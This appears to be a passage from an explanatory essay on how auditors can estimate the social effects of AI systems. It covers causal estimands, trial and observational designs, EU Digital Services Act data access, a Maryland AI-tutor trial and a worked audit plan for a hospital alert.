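| Should slightly more people have it? | Marginal policy effect | Slightly more use, or current use | 0 |
| Does it harm people who don't use it? | Effect on the untreated at the actual level of use | Non-users now, or the same people if no one used it | −10 points |
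| Could the operator withdraw it safely? | Skilling effect | People who have just lost it, or people who never had it | Unknown without applicants who have lost the tool |
| How much could the operator do? | Performative power | The most disruptive available action, or no action | 0.20, if the operator can swap access between users and non-users |

The 20-point advantage that an ordinary trial would find doesn't answer any of the first four questions.

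### Why each question needs its own estimand

Deciding whether to have a system at all means deciding for everyone together, so the auditor should estimate the global effect. If the system will only reach some people, the auditor should compare that level of coverage with none. In the translation market, half coverage leaves freelancers' average income unchanged, but full coverage lowers it.

Deciding whether to issue a few more licences requires an estimate of the marginal effect at the current level of use, which can have the opposite sign to the global effect. When 10% of the translators have the tool, each additional user raises the freelancers' combined income by $12 a week. This gain falls to zero at 25% coverage and becomes a loss beyond that. An auditor who considered only freelancers' income could therefore support a small extension and oppose a full roll-out.

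For harm to non-users, Huber defines the effect as

E[Y(0, g) − Y(0, 0) | untreated, with exposure g]

The first number in each bracket is the person's own treatment, and g is their actual exposure to other people's treatment. At half coverage, translators without the tool earn $100 a week less than they would if nobody had it. Estimating the effect of one more user wouldn't capture this harm, because all the current users together cause it.

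The skilling effect matters for withdrawal because switching a system off doesn't return people to where they started. In the earlier example of doctors reading scans, withdrawing the aid would lower accuracy by 12 points. Half of that drop is the loss of the aid's benefit, which comes with any withdrawal, and the other half is lost skill, which retraining might restore.

Performative power suits a regulator deciding which operators to watch. An operator may be able to redirect a lot of traffic but not have done so yet, and an estimate of its past effects would then be close to zero.

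### Counting people's reactions

An impact penalty that counts people's reactions gives the agent a reason to control them. An audit normally creates no such incentive, because the system isn't trained to improve the auditor's result. The auditor can therefore use the total effect, which includes the rival losing a job and the doctor no longer practising. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is similarly broad. It requires the largest services to assess risks from their design and also "from the use made of their services" (quoted in Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

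This advantage disappears if the operator trains the system on audit scores or pays its staff according to them. An operator judged by its number of complaints, for instance, could make it harder to complain.

Assigning responsibility can still require separating the system's effect from people's reactions. Suppose two radiologists read every scan at a hospital, which then buys an AI aid and drops the second reader. Missed cancers rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000 scans, but would have fallen to 3 if the hospital had added the aid and kept both readers. The total effect is +2, and the controlled direct effect with two readers is −1. The audit should report the total effect because patients experienced it. A court dividing the blame between the vendor and the hospital also needs the direct effect, which researchers can estimate by experiment because hospitals can set the number of readers. Even then,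 the two effects wouldn't settle who is to blame, since the vendor may have sold the aid as a replacement for the second reader.

### Randomising from inside and from outside

An auditor who can randomise within the operator's system could in principle estimate any of the first four effects and test some of the actions that determine the operator's power. This may require randomising whole markets or time periods, varying the share of users treated in each market, or withdrawing the system from some people. The sealed sub-platforms on Weixin Channels show how elaborate an operator's experiments can be. But no operator can randomise access to its competitors' products, so even this auditor can measure only the effect of one system while the others remain available.

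An auditor can work without the operator's help by recruiting volunteers and changing what they see, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with their browser extension. The operator then has no say in which changes the auditor tests. But a few thousand volunteers hardly affect prices, workplace norms or a model's training data, so the experiment estimates the effect of changing one person's access to the system, or what they see on screen, while everyone else carries on as before. If users don't affect one another, this effect can provide a lower bound on performative power. The experiment can't estimate the global effect or the harm to non-users.

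Auditors could also randomly assign volunteers to keep a tool or give it up for a month. Comparing the two groups would give the doctors' 12-point gap, not the skilling effect of −6, because random assignment cannot turn current users into people who never had the tool.

### When the auditor can only observe

A *staggered roll-out* gives some people a system earlier than others, so those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Chen and Stratton's study of firms adopting AI coding tools is an example. The method requires that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the system, and that early adopters don't affect late ones. The second condition fails if both compete for the same customers.

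When the system affects everyone, the auditor can instead forecast what would have happened from each group's own past. With two earlier periods and a straight-line trend, Huber's forecast is

2 × (average in the last period before launch) − (average in the period before that)

Suppose workers who never used a writing tool got callbacks on 8.2% of their applications in one quarter and 8.0% in the next, both before the tool was introduced. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 7.8% for the following quarter. If the actual rate is 7.3%, the estimated effect on non-users is −0.5 percentage points. As a check, Huber also proposes applying the same calculation to people the tool supposedly can't affect. The result should be about zero. If it isn't, either the forecast is wrong or the tool does affect them.

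Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, show that such forecasts can recover a policy's total effect without an exposure mapping. One of their test cases is police protection in Buenos Aires after a 1994 terrorist attack. The protection may have moved car thieves to nearby streets, making those streets a poor comparison. They consider forecasts more credible in the short term. Even in the short term, the estimated effect of the system includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. For the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, a forecast would have mixed the tool's effects with those of GPT-4.

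Sudden outages and bans remove a system at a time that has little to do with how its users were doing. At the end of March 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing such blocks rose. The economists' later analysis of a larger sample found a short-term increase in output among less experienced programmers, so the first result may not be robust. When people can evade a ban within days, its effect reflects the disruption rather than the value of the tool. If a removal holds, the loss it causes equals the global effect minus the skilling effect.

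If the data don't determine a single value for an effect, the auditor can report *bounds*, the range of values consistent with what is known. Suppose 100 doctors who always use the scan-reading aid are asked to work without it. Eighty agree and get 64% of cases right, and 20 refuse. The average for all 100 would be 51% if the refusers got every case wrong and 71% if they got every case right. Doctors who never had the aid get 70%, so the skilling effect is between −19 and +1 points. Assuming that the refusers would have done no better than the others narrows this to between −19 and −6. In a real example, METR described the result of its second coding trial as a likely lower bound, though it based this on a judgment about who was missing rather than on a worst-case calculation.

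### What EU law offers researchers in late 2026

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act cover services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services on 31 August 2026, classing it as a search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that ChatGPT's search function now falls under duties that include independent audits and data access, so an auditor who wants to know how ChatGPT affects homework or programming may get little help from the law.

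Researchers have separate legal routes to public and non-public data. Only vetted researchers at academic institutions who are studying a systemic risk can request non-public data. They have to apply separately for each platform, and a national regulator decides. As of 16 September, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Access to public data varies because platforms disagree about what counts as public. In July, the Commission accepted the social network X's plan for opening its data to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

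Access to a platform's data doesn't give outside researchers the power to run experiments. But platforms constantly run their own randomised tests, and researchers have asked for the records. With those records, an outside team could analyse experiments, though only the ones the platform had chosen to run.

The largest services also have to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. These audits examine a platform's safeguards, but confirming that every required safeguard is in place doesn't establish what would have happened to the platform's users otherwise.

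### What a university tutoring trial estimated

The University of Maryland's provost wanted evidence before giving an AI tutor to all 40,000 students, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The university let researchers run a randomised trial in its own courses. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, published in October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the tutor in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, equivalent to a student in the middle of the class falling to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker statistical support.

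Because access went to instructors, either everyone in a class had the tutor or nobody did. The −0.37 therefore estimates the effect of offering the tutor to a whole class, including any influence between classmates and any change in how the instructor taught. It is close to a global effect for a class, but not for the university, where most teaching carried on as before. It is also not the effect of AI compared with no AI, because students had other AI tools, as Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*.

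The 0.37 standard deviation fall in grades isn't the effect of using the tutor either, because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it. If the whole effect came through those students, and use was similar in the same-course sections, their grades would have fallen by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1%. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that the result is implausible on its face and that any real effect must have come about in another way. For example, an official tutor might have encouraged students to use other chatbots, or led instructors to offer less help themselves.

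Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the trial had 30 independently assigned units rather than 2,379. If average grades differed between instructors by 0.5 standard deviations for unrelated reasons, such as strict marking, a comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others would have a standard error of about 0.18. The same-course comparison used only some of the instructors.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial compared each class with its own past results, which removes stable differences between classes. It also used uncurved scores, typically from supervised exams on paper. Curving grades within each class would hide any gain the whole class shared, just as counting hires would hide an improvement in everyone's applications if the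 number of jobs were fixed. The instructors designed the AI used in this trial, so the two results can both be right.

For a decision about all 40,000 students, randomising classes was better than randomising students within them. But students take several courses at once and may put time saved in one into another, which a comparison of classes would miss. The provost told Palmer that the study had no clear findings, and the university has held off on the roll-out.

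### An audit plan for a clinical alert

Suppose a group of 40 hospitals is about to install software that warns staff when a patient may be getting worse. The auditor can decide which hospitals switch it on and when.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | Should the group keep the alert, and what would happen if it later withdrew it? |
| Units | The auditor randomises hospitals, clinicians see the alerts, and the outcome is whether each patient dies within 30 days |
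| Alternative world | The same hospitals with ordinary monitoring, and with whatever chatbots staff already use |
| Exposures | Whether the hospital has the alert now, how long each clinician has worked with it, and how many other patients on the ward triggered it that shift |
| Horizon | One year, split into two half-years |
| Design | Ten hospitals on each of four randomly assigned schedules |

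Randomising patients would give a larger sample, but a nurse who answers one patient's alert has to leave another patient. The auditor therefore counts every patient on the wards, including those who never triggered an alert. Where the alert is off, the software still records the warnings it would have given, a practice that Wang and Baiocchi describe. These records help interpret a null result. If the warnings were accurate but clinicians didn't act on them, the hospitals may need a better way to deliver them rather than a better algorithm.

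The schedules are the smallest version of the double-wedge design. The death rates are invented to show how the auditor would read the results.

| Alert in first half-year | Alert in second half-year | Deaths per 1,000 patients in second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 38 |
| Off | On | 36 |
| On | Off | 42 |
| Off | Off | 40 |

The global effect is −2 deaths per 1,000. The alert prevents four deaths per 1,000 in its first six months, but habituation then halves that benefit. The skilling effect is +2, so switching the alert off would raise deaths by four per 1,000, two of them because clinicians had lost skill. Based on these figures, the group should keep the alert and retrain staff before ever switching it off.

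Forty hospitals might not be enough to show this. If death rates differed between hospitals by 5 per 1,000 for other reasons, each comparison of ten hospitals with ten others would have a margin of error of more than 4 per 1,000, twice the global effect. The auditor should calculate this margin before starting. Adjusting for each hospital's past death rate would help, as would a more sensitive main outcome, such as the time until treatment.

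The plan would leave several effects unmeasured. Clinicians who dislike losing the alert may move to another hospital, and patients may go to hospitals outside the group. If the vendor retrains the software on data from all 40 hospitals, the comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining. The vendor could also change how many warnings staff see by moving the risk threshold. No schedule tests this, so the plan gives only a lower bound on the vendor's power. One year is too short to show what happens to doctors who train with the alert from the start and never learn to work without it.
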